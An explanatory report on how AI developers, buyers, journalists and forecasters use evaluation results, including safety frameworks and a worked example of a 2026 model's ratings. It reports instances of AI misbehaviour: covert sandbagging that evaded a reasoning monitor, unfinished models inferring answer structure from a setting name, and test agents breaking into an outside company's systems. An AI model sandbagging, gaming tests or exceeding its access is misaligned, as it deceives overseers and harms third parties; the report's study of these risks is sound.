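AI developers use evaluation results to guide training, decide whether and how to release a model, and advertise it. These uses can conflict. Manheim points out that a test a developer used to build a model can't also demonstrate the model's abilities, because the developer has in effect trained the model for the test. A careful developer keeps some tests for building and others for reporting, but outsiders can rarely check which tests were used for which purpose.

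### Steering training

Developers do most of this testing privately. While training a model, they must choose what text to include, which training methods to use and which checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) to continue from. They can seldom settle these questions from theory, so they try the alternatives, run the same internal tests on each and keep whichever scores best, a process they call hill-climbing.

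Suppose a developer wants to know whether to add more medical text to its training data. It trains two small models, identical except that one gets the extra text, and tests both on the same 2,000 medical questions. The model without the extra text scores 61% and the model with it scores 64%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the improvement is probably real. But if the developer makes a hundred decisions using the same 2,000 questions, some of the gains will be luck, and others will come from tricks that work only on questions like these. It then needs new questions to find out how good the model is.

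According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses automated attackers to write jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests) and trains its models to resist them. A model could therefore do well on a jailbreak test just because it had practised against the attacker that wrote the prompts. As a partial safeguard, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that it kept out of training.

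Tests that are good for finding faults can still exaggerate progress. OpenAI built one set of safety tests from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Suppose an old model mishandles 10% of difficult conversations, and its developer builds a test from only those. The old model would score 0%. A new model that also mishandles 10% of difficult conversations, but whose failures are unrelated to the old model's, would score about 90% without being any safer overall. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use, and that its jailbreak prompts put earlier models at a disadvantage because attackers wrote them to defeat those models.

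Evaluation can also determine whether training continues. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Soon afterwards, early results suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to study how the models behaved. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

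### How a test result leads to a safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards or release decisions to evaluation results. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model. It describes how the developer tested the model, what protections it added, and how it applied the framework's general rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, works roughly like this:

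1. OpenAI picks a type of severe harm to track. There are three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.
2. It describes two levels of capability in each category. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open up new routes.
3. Its staff choose tests that stand in for the capability. They often set an indicative cut-off, a score that suggests the model may have reached the level.
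4. They run the tests with different prompts and tools to draw out the model's best performance.
5. The company weighs the scores together with expert assessments and outside tests, and decides which level the model has reached.
6. The level determines the safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.
7. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards to require, and the company's leadership decides whether they are sufficient.

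OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves much to judgement. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests and had not yet specified the responses to Critical thresholds.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

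In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so OpenAI gave Astra four sets of troubleshooting questions. OpenAI reasons that one of a novice's main obstacles is a lack of laboratory skill, especially in working out why an experiment failed.

| Subject of the questions | Number | Cut-off | Where the cut-off comes from | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
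|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 322 | 31% | about the 80th percentile of experts | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 80th percentile of experts | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 60 | 80% | experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 80th percentile of experts | 48.44% | 63.46% |

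Astra passed three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. One of those passes depends on how the company counts refusals. Astra is trained to refuse some dangerous questions, so a plain score could understate what it knows. OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit. On the 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, the scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the 80% cut-off, so generous counting doesn't seem to explain the pass.

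These scores may not show what a novice could do with Astra's help. A model may correctly explain why an experiment failed, but its user may still lack the skill to repeat it properly. OpenAI acknowledges that studies of people working in real laboratories could change its conclusion. It also thinks that two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated. Without them, Astra would have passed one test out of two.

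To reach Critical in biology, a model would have to help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI ran four tests of biological prediction and included a version of Astra that it had not trained to refuse. No result crossed a cut-off, but the cut-offs are preliminary, and for three of the tests OpenAI set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It also retired two older tests. In one, the model was not supposed to know that each question had exactly one right answer, but some unfinished versions of Astra worked this out from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a software setting.

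The cybersecurity rating relied heavily on expert assessments. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript. But on one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another published flaw that it recalled. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then built a test from 20 more recent flaws, so that Astra was less likely to have seen them in training. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

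OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

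An outside company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Resources may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper copies, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. OpenAI's results are good evidence that Astra can break into some well-protected systems, but weaker evidence that it can break into "many". The Critical rating therefore looks somewhat cautious. It obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, though it also signaled to potential customers that the model was unusually powerful.

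OpenAI began adding safeguards before it had settled on the rating. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, isolated test environments and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. The released version has further protections, including:

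- stronger training to refuse harmful cyber requests
- software that looks for misuse across several conversations
- restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities
- a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task

These protections are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that its internal monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watched.

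The procedure assumes that the model does its best on the tests. OpenAI checked what would happen if Astra deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When told to sandbag, Astra lowered its accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught the sandbagging on less than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

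This experiment shows that Astra can hide its abilities, but there was no sign that it does so unprompted. Even when told about the monitor, it concealed its sandbagging only if the instructions also told it to evade detection. Still, a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence that the model is safe to release. The problem mainly affects ratings like "below High" in AI self-improvement, because a model can fake a failure more easily than a successful cyberattack.

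### How Anthropic's framework differs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also matches capabilities to safeguards.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic technical education make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filter dangerous requests and answers, restrict exemptions to trusted users, and keep searching for jailbreaks |
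| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Sabotage important work, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems | Publish the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue unusually ambitious security projects, and get outside review |

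In September, for example, Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, so the protections for known weapons apply.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify in advance which tests the company will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company thinks AI is changing too quickly for that, and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. This avoids relying on a test that models may soon saturate. But it makes the policy harder for outsiders to enforce, because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and would prefer outside bodies to judge such arguments.

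The research threshold is more specific. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected to double, for reasons that probably include automated research. If computing and better methods together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

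The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An earlier version committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The worry is reasonable, but dropping the commitment weakens the link between a test result and a safeguard, because the company can now find that a model has crossed a threshold without being bound to meet the full standard it recommends for the industry.

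Anthropic explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it has to publish every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what to do. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore leave the decision to people inside the company, even when outsiders run some of the tests.

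Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that Google DeepMind has also tied its release decisions to internal capability thresholds. Developers keep revising these frameworks as their models change. OpenAI announced in August that it would extend its own, and in September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal would require evaluation much earlier than a rule about release does.

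### Advertising the model

Developers also use scores to persuade people that a model is good. Researchers once compared AI systems mainly in peer-reviewed papers, but Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts now largely define the state of the art. They found that 11 major developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in just one release.

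Models from different companies are hard to compare because developers often highlight different benchmarks. About 146 of the 231 benchmarks were highlighted by only one developer, which leaves 85 that at least two highlighted. The percentages suggest that about 57 of the 146 appeared in several releases by the same developer. Readers can use those 57 to compare a company's new model with its older ones, but not with a rival's.

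The percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat, because they give an obscure benchmark the same weight as GPQA Diamond, a science test that was among the few highlighted by many developers. Two releases could share several popular tests even if most of the other benchmarks on the list appeared only once. The study also covers only the results developers chose to highlight, and system cards might report more.

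Even a shared benchmark can mislead if the developer picks it after seeing the results. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which scores higher on each. Each model will lead on about ten. If each company advertises only the benchmarks where its model leads, both can truthfully claim the better score on every benchmark they advertise.

Baack and colleagues also find that developers attribute different abilities to the same benchmark, depending on the story they want to tell. In the second most popular category, "general knowledge application", many tests mostly cover science and mathematics, though their makers claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly. They conclude that highlighted benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. That seems fair for the many benchmarks that only one developer uses, but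 less convincing for the few that most developers report, because rivals can at least try to reproduce those results.

### When a score becomes a target

A measure tends to become less informative once people aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a developer has ten weeks to improve a model. A week of work on general reasoning adds 1 point to the model's score on a mathematics benchmark and also helps users, while a week of practice on questions in the benchmark's style adds 3 points without helping users. A developer that cares only about the score will choose the practice and gain 30 points instead of 10. Its competitors then have to do the same or look worse. This can happen without anyone cheating, and a 20-point lead that was once good evidence of greater ability might now reflect only more practice.

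*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now called Arena, collects public votes. A user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The votes determine each model's score under Elo, a rating system from chess. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

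Developers can learn what Arena's voters like, even though the prompts change too often for memorised answers to help much. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't want. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Private testing can help a developer find out which version people prefer before releasing it. But the highest of 27 scores is partly due to luck, as is the best result among the 60 setups for fixing bugs. If the variants were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. That would raise the expected share of wins against an equal rival only from 50% to about 53%, but it could change the order of models with similar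 scores.

Collecting fresh votes on the chosen variant would remove the luck, but a variant that won because it suited Arena's voters particularly well would keep winning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that access to Arena's data makes it easier to fit a model to those voters, and that companies selling closed models had more of this data than open-source developers. In its experiments, even limited extra data produced relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts resembling Arena's. A gain of that size would raise a model's score from 20% to about 42%.

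The 112% gain, the largest the study found, was measured on ArenaHard rather than the live leaderboard. It shows that training on such data can greatly improve results on similar prompts, but not that any company's Arena ranking rose by a comparable amount. The study concludes that models were adapting to what scores well on Arena rather than improving in general. The strongest evidence for that would be a model that improved on Arena but not on other tests of the same abilities.

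### Would secret tests help?

Keeping test questions secret is an obvious response, because developers can't practise on questions they haven't seen. Dave and colleagues used a computer simulation to explore how secrecy might affect a whole market. The simulation runs for 40 monthly rounds and has six types of actor: model developers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes scores, consumers choose models partly by those scores, and funders give more money to successful developers. In some versions, language models play the developers, funders and regulator. In others, these actors follow fixed rules.

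Each simulated AI model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark's score is a weighted average of these abilities plus random error. Each consumer group's satisfaction is a different weighted average, with weights based on what that group needs. The researchers measured the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs the benchmark most closely matches.

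In runs with language models in the main roles, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks when secret tests replaced public ones. It widened on the other three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In runs that used fixed rules instead of language models, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

The gap between test scores and users' satisfaction can widen on a secret test because it may weight abilities slightly differently from the public one. Suppose a model scores 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in medical knowledge, and doctors need 20% reasoning and 80% knowledge. Their satisfaction is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. A public test that gives reasoning a weight of 35% produces a score of 0.605, and a secret test that gives it 50% produces 0.65. The gap doubles from 0.045 to 0.09, although the model hasn't changed. In the simulation, the gap for clinical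 reasoning widened for much the same reason, because most of the benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning than to knowledge and developers had invested accordingly.

This result depends heavily on how the researchers represented secrecy, which was mainly by changing the weights. Those changes had to stand in for memorisation, practice on similar questions and deliberate attempts to make the secret test harder. When the researchers kept the weights the same and only hid the questions, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the runs with fixed rules, more than 90% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and very little came from developers changing what they worked on. The simulation therefore gives little guidance on whether secret tests would discourage developers from training for the test, which is the main reason to use them.

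The choice of benchmarks also affected the results. When the simulation started with a test of specialist knowledge, the gap for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules, while the gap for instruction following always did. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, not as measurements or predictions of the real market. The most useful one is that a secret test can be harder to game but still be a worse guide for users if it rewards the wrong abilities. Researchers could test this by comparing models' scores on public and secret versions of a real benchmark with the satisfaction of people who use those models for that kind of work.

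## How do buyers, investors, journalists and forecasters use evaluation results?

Buyers use published scores mainly to narrow their choice of models, then decide using their own tests and impressions. Investors put $350 million into one evaluation company in 2026, but this doesn't show that scores influence which AI developers they back. Journalists can easily leave out the conditions of a test when they turn a score into a headline. Forecasters probably depend on evaluation more than the other three groups, because they need measurements of past progress to predict future progress.

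### What benchmark users told interviewers

In September 2024, *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviewees included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

People in all three groups found scores useful for comparing models, but they differed on whether a better score was enough. It could be enough for researchers. One team lead said a paper wouldn't get published if its method didn't beat the benchmark, and a doctoral student said the goal in academia was to push the number higher.

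People who worked on products or policy also had to know whether a model was good enough, which they couldn't learn from a ranking. Suppose one model leaves a patient's allergies out of 4% of its summaries and another leaves them out of 2%. The second is better, but a hospital might reasonably refuse both. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people.

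Low scores had more effect than high ones. When a score fell, developers looked for a mistake, undid a change or tried to swap in another version of the model before release. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A high score rarely settled anything. This makes sense if a benchmark tests an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for a job. A model that can't follow simple instructions will probably make a bad office assistant, but one that can may still be too slow, expensive or prone to mishandling private data.

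The evidence for this pattern is better for developers than for buyers, because most of the people who described low scores stopping a model were building models themselves. The interviews also conflict, as one software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark. Hardy and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and social media, so their 19 interviews can show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

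The main complaint was that the tests didn't resemble the work. One developer read through the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020, and found many of them irrelevant or wrong. A medical AI researcher found that multiple-choice results were a poor guide to performance in a clinic. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which performed as well as their accuracy against experts' labels had suggested. Speech recognition was an exception, because its usual metric counts the words a system gets wrong, which is close to what users care about.

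Hardy and colleagues use a theory of technology adoption to explain why people keep using tests they distrust. The theory lists four conditions: people expect the tool to do its job, they find it easy to use, others expect them to use it, and they have the necessary support. Public benchmarks mostly met the last three, but the people working on products and policy doubted that the benchmarks did their job. A company may therefore quote a benchmark because everyone else does, even if its staff give the result little weight.

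### Testing in-house

Several interviewees had built their own tests. One was making benchmarks for particular industrial uses. Another needed a safety test based on an employer's policy, since a public benchmark would apply somebody else's definition of safe. A policy researcher had experts write the rubrics for grading answers, and gave them software that showed how each change to a rubric affected the grades.

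Other organisations used no benchmark. At one company, staff judged the outputs by hand because the improvements they cared about were too subtle for an automatic score to capture. People in all three groups thought human judgement should supplement benchmarks, though many said paying people to label outputs was expensive. Even in-house benchmarks often proved inadequate for major decisions about products and policy.

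Hardy and colleagues don't follow any of these tests through to a purchase, so an invented example may help. Suppose the online shop that sorts its reviews now wants a model to draft replies to complaints. It picks 300 recent complaints at random and removes the customers' names. The staff who normally answer complaints agree that an acceptable draft must have the right order details and must not promise a refund the shop doesn't owe. Two models then each draft a reply to every complaint, and the staff grade all 600 drafts without knowing which model wrote which.

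| | Model B's draft acceptable | Model B's draft unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's draft acceptable | 246 | 24 |
| Model A's draft unacceptable | 12 | 18 |

Of 300 complaints, Model A wrote acceptable drafts for 270 (90%) and Model B for 258 (86%). The difference comes from the 36 complaints where only one model succeeded, which was A in 24 cases and B in 12. The standard error of the difference is √(36 − 12²/300) / 300, or about 2 percentage points. A is probably better, but its true lead could be from about zero to 8 points.

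The shop can work out what that lead is worth. Suppose that writing a reply from scratch takes five minutes, reading a draft takes one minute, and fixing a bad draft takes another eight. For every 100 complaints, the staff would need 500 minutes without a model, 180 minutes with A and 212 minutes with B. Either model would save more than half their time, but A would save 32 minutes more than B. If a minute of staff time costs 50 cents, that difference is worth $16, or 16 cents a draft.

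If A costs 25 cents more per draft than B, the shop should probably buy B, even though A scored higher. The choice isn't certain, because an 8-point lead would be worth 32 cents a draft. The shop could test more complaints to narrow the range, or decide that a possible saving of a few cents isn't worth more testing.

These sums assume that staff notice every bad draft. If they came to trust the model and missed half of the bad drafts, about 7 in every 100 customers would get a bad reply from Model B. Grading by people who knew they were looking for mistakes can't show the shop how often staff would miss them. To find out, the shop would need a trial in which staff used the model during their normal work.

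### What readers of published results find missing

A buyer that can't afford its own test must rely on other people's results, which are often published without the information needed to interpret them. Between February and April 2026, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who produce or use evaluation results, as part of developing a reporting tool called Evaluation Cards. The paper lists 12 participants, though the number in its abstract is 10. They worked for companies, governments, universities and non-profits, mostly in North America. Four questions came up repeatedly in the interviews.

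| What readers wanted to know | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Could someone else rerun this test? | Nearly all technical evaluators and most policy participants |
| Is there enough documentation to interpret the score? | Mainly policy participants and others who use scores in decisions |
| Who reported the result, and was it the developer? | All policy participants |
| Can this score be compared with another? | Both groups |

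The policy participants also wanted clear takeaways, because officials have little time to piece together technical details. This makes evaluation reports harder to write, since an engineer may want the exact limit on the length of a model's answers, while an official may need a sentence explaining that two scores aren't comparable.

Reuel and colleagues checked the public record for 28 items of documentation on each benchmark and found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of them, or about three. The record had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In those cases, the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

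Three organisations reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The gap of 71 problems is far too large to be due to chance. Differences in how the organisations ran the test are a likely cause. A buyer who saw only one of the scores could be misled, because they would have no reason to suspect that the others differed.

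Evaluation Cards displays the same record in two ways. A research view lists the missing settings, and a summary view states in plain language that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. Two interviewees praised the tool, but this is weak evidence that it helps, because its makers found participants through their own contacts. The tool deliberately doesn't rate whether a score is good enough, since that depends on the use, though this is often what a buyer most needs to know.

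### Testing where people use the system

Two proposals from 2026 try to help with that question. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. The paper uses "user entropy" to mean the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit a tool into their work. Benchmarks usually remove this variety so that every model faces the same conditions. FRAME aims to measure it because it can determine whether a system is useful.

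The plan has two main parts, a "testing sandbox" and a "metrics hub". In the sandbox, large panels of people do realistic tasks with a commercial AI system and report how they used it, worked around it or gave up on it. Automated scripts take the system through the same tasks. FRAME then sorts the records from the people and the scripts by the same criteria, once with a method based on human observation and once with a language model. The hub turns the results into indicators for managers, such as how much work people had to redo.

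Schwartz and Waters imagine a transport company that wants to know which steps in handling a delay still need a dispatcher. If scripts produced the right notice to passengers in 95% of cases, but people using the same system did so in only 80%, the company would learn that a better model might not solve its problem and that changing the interface or training its staff might work better.

FRAME's tests would still differ from real work because, to protect confidential information, FRAME would recreate an organisation's tasks in the sandbox instead of observing its employees. A panel member handling an imaginary delay doesn't have hundreds of real passengers waiting. If people trust an AI system too much mainly when they are busy, the sandbox tests could underestimate the problem.

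The other proposal covers an earlier step, deciding what to measure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends starting with the people who will choose the system, use it or be affected by it. Evaluators interview them, study the organisation's documents and map how the work gets done. They then turn vague worries into things someone can observe, and record these in a "Context Brief" along with what remains uncertain.

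In one hypothetical example, a rail operator with 1,000 employees is considering an AI tool to rank job applicants. The tool includes a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about candidates. Managers worry that staff will rely on the tool too much. The brief therefore covers how often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application, and whether anyone records the overrides.

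Even a well-chosen indicator can be ambiguous. If recruiters override only 3% of rankings, the tool may be right, or the recruiters may have no time to check it. The operator could learn more by showing recruiters some applications in random order. If they still favoured whoever appeared at the top, they would be responding to the position more than to the candidate.

Neither proposal seems to have produced published results from a real deployment. Schwartz and Waters describe infrastructure that FRAME was still developing, and in November 2026 Virginia State University's *FRAME* described the project's aims and methods but reported no findings. Holmes and colleagues leave trials of their process to future work. They warn that many organisations lack the skills it requires, and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. Both proposals address a real weakness in benchmarks,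 but it isn't yet known whether they lead to better purchases than a simple pilot would.

### Investors and insurers

The company behind Arena, the leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, shows how much money evaluation now attracts. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the figures for the company's two funding rounds in 2026. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) gives its annualised revenue for June, which is what it would earn in a year at that month's rate of sales.

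| Month in 2026 | New investment | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June | – | – | $100 million |
| October | $200 million | $3.1 billion | more than $100 million |

Arena earns its revenue from a paid evaluation service, and that revenue grew faster than the company's valuation between January and October. The valuation was about 57 times annualised revenue in January and no more than 31 times in October. Arena now measures factual accuracy and how well agents do tasks such as coding and document analysis, as well as users' preferences. In October it added an index of how far AI departs from human values in real use.

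These figures are good evidence that customers will pay for evaluation and that investors expect more customers to do so. They are much weaker evidence that the results change what anyone buys, because a developer could pay for an evaluation to find faults in a model before release or to have a good score to advertise. The October report on Arena describes companies looking for benchmarks to help them choose between models, but it gives no example of a company that chose one this way.

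Artificial Analysis, which publishes an index of model performance, addresses buyers more directly. Its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* invites readers to choose the best model "for your use case", and compares models by speed and cost as well as ability. It recommends models based on how much a customer cares about each. It also offers a tool for building a custom benchmark, which is close to what many of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed wanted. These features show what the company thinks buyers need, but not how many buyers follow its advice.

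Buyers who do use the index need to check its version. Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 on 4 September 2026 and version 4.3 three days later. Version 4.3 replaced a banking test and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench. By November the index had reached version 5. If a purchasing department had required a score of at least 60 in August, that score could have meant a different standard by the end of the year.

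It is harder to establish whether scores influence investment in the developers themselves. Hardy and colleagues interviewed only one venture capitalist, too few to show how investors behave. Comparing developers' rankings with their funding wouldn't settle the question either, because a good model tends both to score well and to attract paying customers. Developers near the top of a leaderboard would probably raise more money even if no investor looked at it.

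Changes to the tests could provide better evidence of whether rankings influence investors. When an index replaces one of its tests, a model's rank can suddenly change even though the model is the same. If investors became more willing to fund developers whose models had moved up for this reason, the ranking would be the likely cause. Researchers could look for a similar effect in share prices, although many leading developers' finances also depend on businesses other than AI.

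To price insurance for a company's chatbot, an insurer would need to estimate how often the chatbot will cause a loss and how large the losses will be. Leaderboards don't provide this information. Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a year and a serious mistake costs $50,000. If it makes one such mistake in every 100,000 conversations, the expected cost is $500,000 a year.

Now suppose the developer tests 1,000 conversations and finds no serious mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the chatbot would make 3,000 serious mistakes a year, at a cost of $150 million. So even a perfect score on this test doesn't show whether the risk is modest or ruinous.

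General-purpose models also make an insurer's total losses harder to predict. Car accidents are mostly independent of one another, so an insurer with many customers can predict its total losses fairly well. But if thousands of companies use the same model, one flaw could cause losses at all of them in the same week. Insurers couldn't tell how likely that is from an average failure rate, however precise. They would also want to know which customers share a model and how quickly its developer could correct a fault.

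### From a score to a headline

A headline can fit a model's name, its score and perhaps a comparison, but seldom the tools the model used or the version of the test, which can change what the score means. GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, and a reporter who quoted only one would be accurate but could easily mislead readers.

Headlines can also turn a result on one test into a claim about a whole subject. The Chinese outlet 量子位 reported Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 under the headline that the last high wall of AI mathematics had fallen. The headline evidently overstated the result, because Astra failed most of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

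Journalists need to choose verbs as carefully as they report numbers. The Decoder reported in a headline that every leading model in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests had "tried to cheat", which in ordinary English suggests an intention to deceive. "Took shortcuts the testers had not intended" would have been closer to the finding. The article included the institute's caution about intent, but many people read only headlines.

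Claims about a test's influence also need checking. Constantin's headline calls Arena the leaderboard "everyone uses", but the summary below it limits the claim to every major AI laboratory. Even the narrower claim doesn't show how the laboratories use Arena. They might use it to decide which version of a model to release, or mainly to get a number for the announcement.

Reporters could avoid many of these problems by adding one sentence. For Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, they could write that the model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its internal reasoning between requests and 62.7% without it. The summary view in Evaluation Cards has a similar purpose. It plainly describes what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for, which a reporter can check before a deadline.

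Reporters can seldom rerun a test themselves, so they depend heavily on whoever publishes the result. Most results in Reuel and colleagues' database had only one such source, and reporters would often be unable to find a second. They can still say in a few words whether the number came from the developer or an outsider, which all the policy participants in Reuel and colleagues' interviews wanted to know.

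### How forecasters use measured trends

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to plot past scores against time, fit a curve and extend it. This is difficult because percentage scores can't exceed 100, and on a hard test they often stay near zero for a while, climb quickly and then level off. A straight line through the early results will give forecasts that are too low, while one through the steep part will soon predict a score above 100%.

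In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he still predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

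A forecast that misses by 62 points may reflect a fairly small error in timing. A model that scores 32% solves about 0.47 problems for each one it fails, and a model that scores 94% solves about 15.7. The second ratio is 33 times the first, or roughly five doublings. A forecaster who missed by this much would be about 15 months too slow if the ratio doubled every three months, or about ten months too slow if it doubled every two.

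Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath, which raised models' scores, may also explain part of the miss. A forecaster in 2025 could have predicted the models' abilities perfectly and still given too low a score. Comparing forecasts fairly therefore requires recording which version of a test each forecast referred to.

Inflated benchmark scores are unlikely to be the only reason forecasts were too low. Developers can raise a score by training for the test, but this doesn't by itself bring in customers, and superforecasters underestimated revenue as well. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

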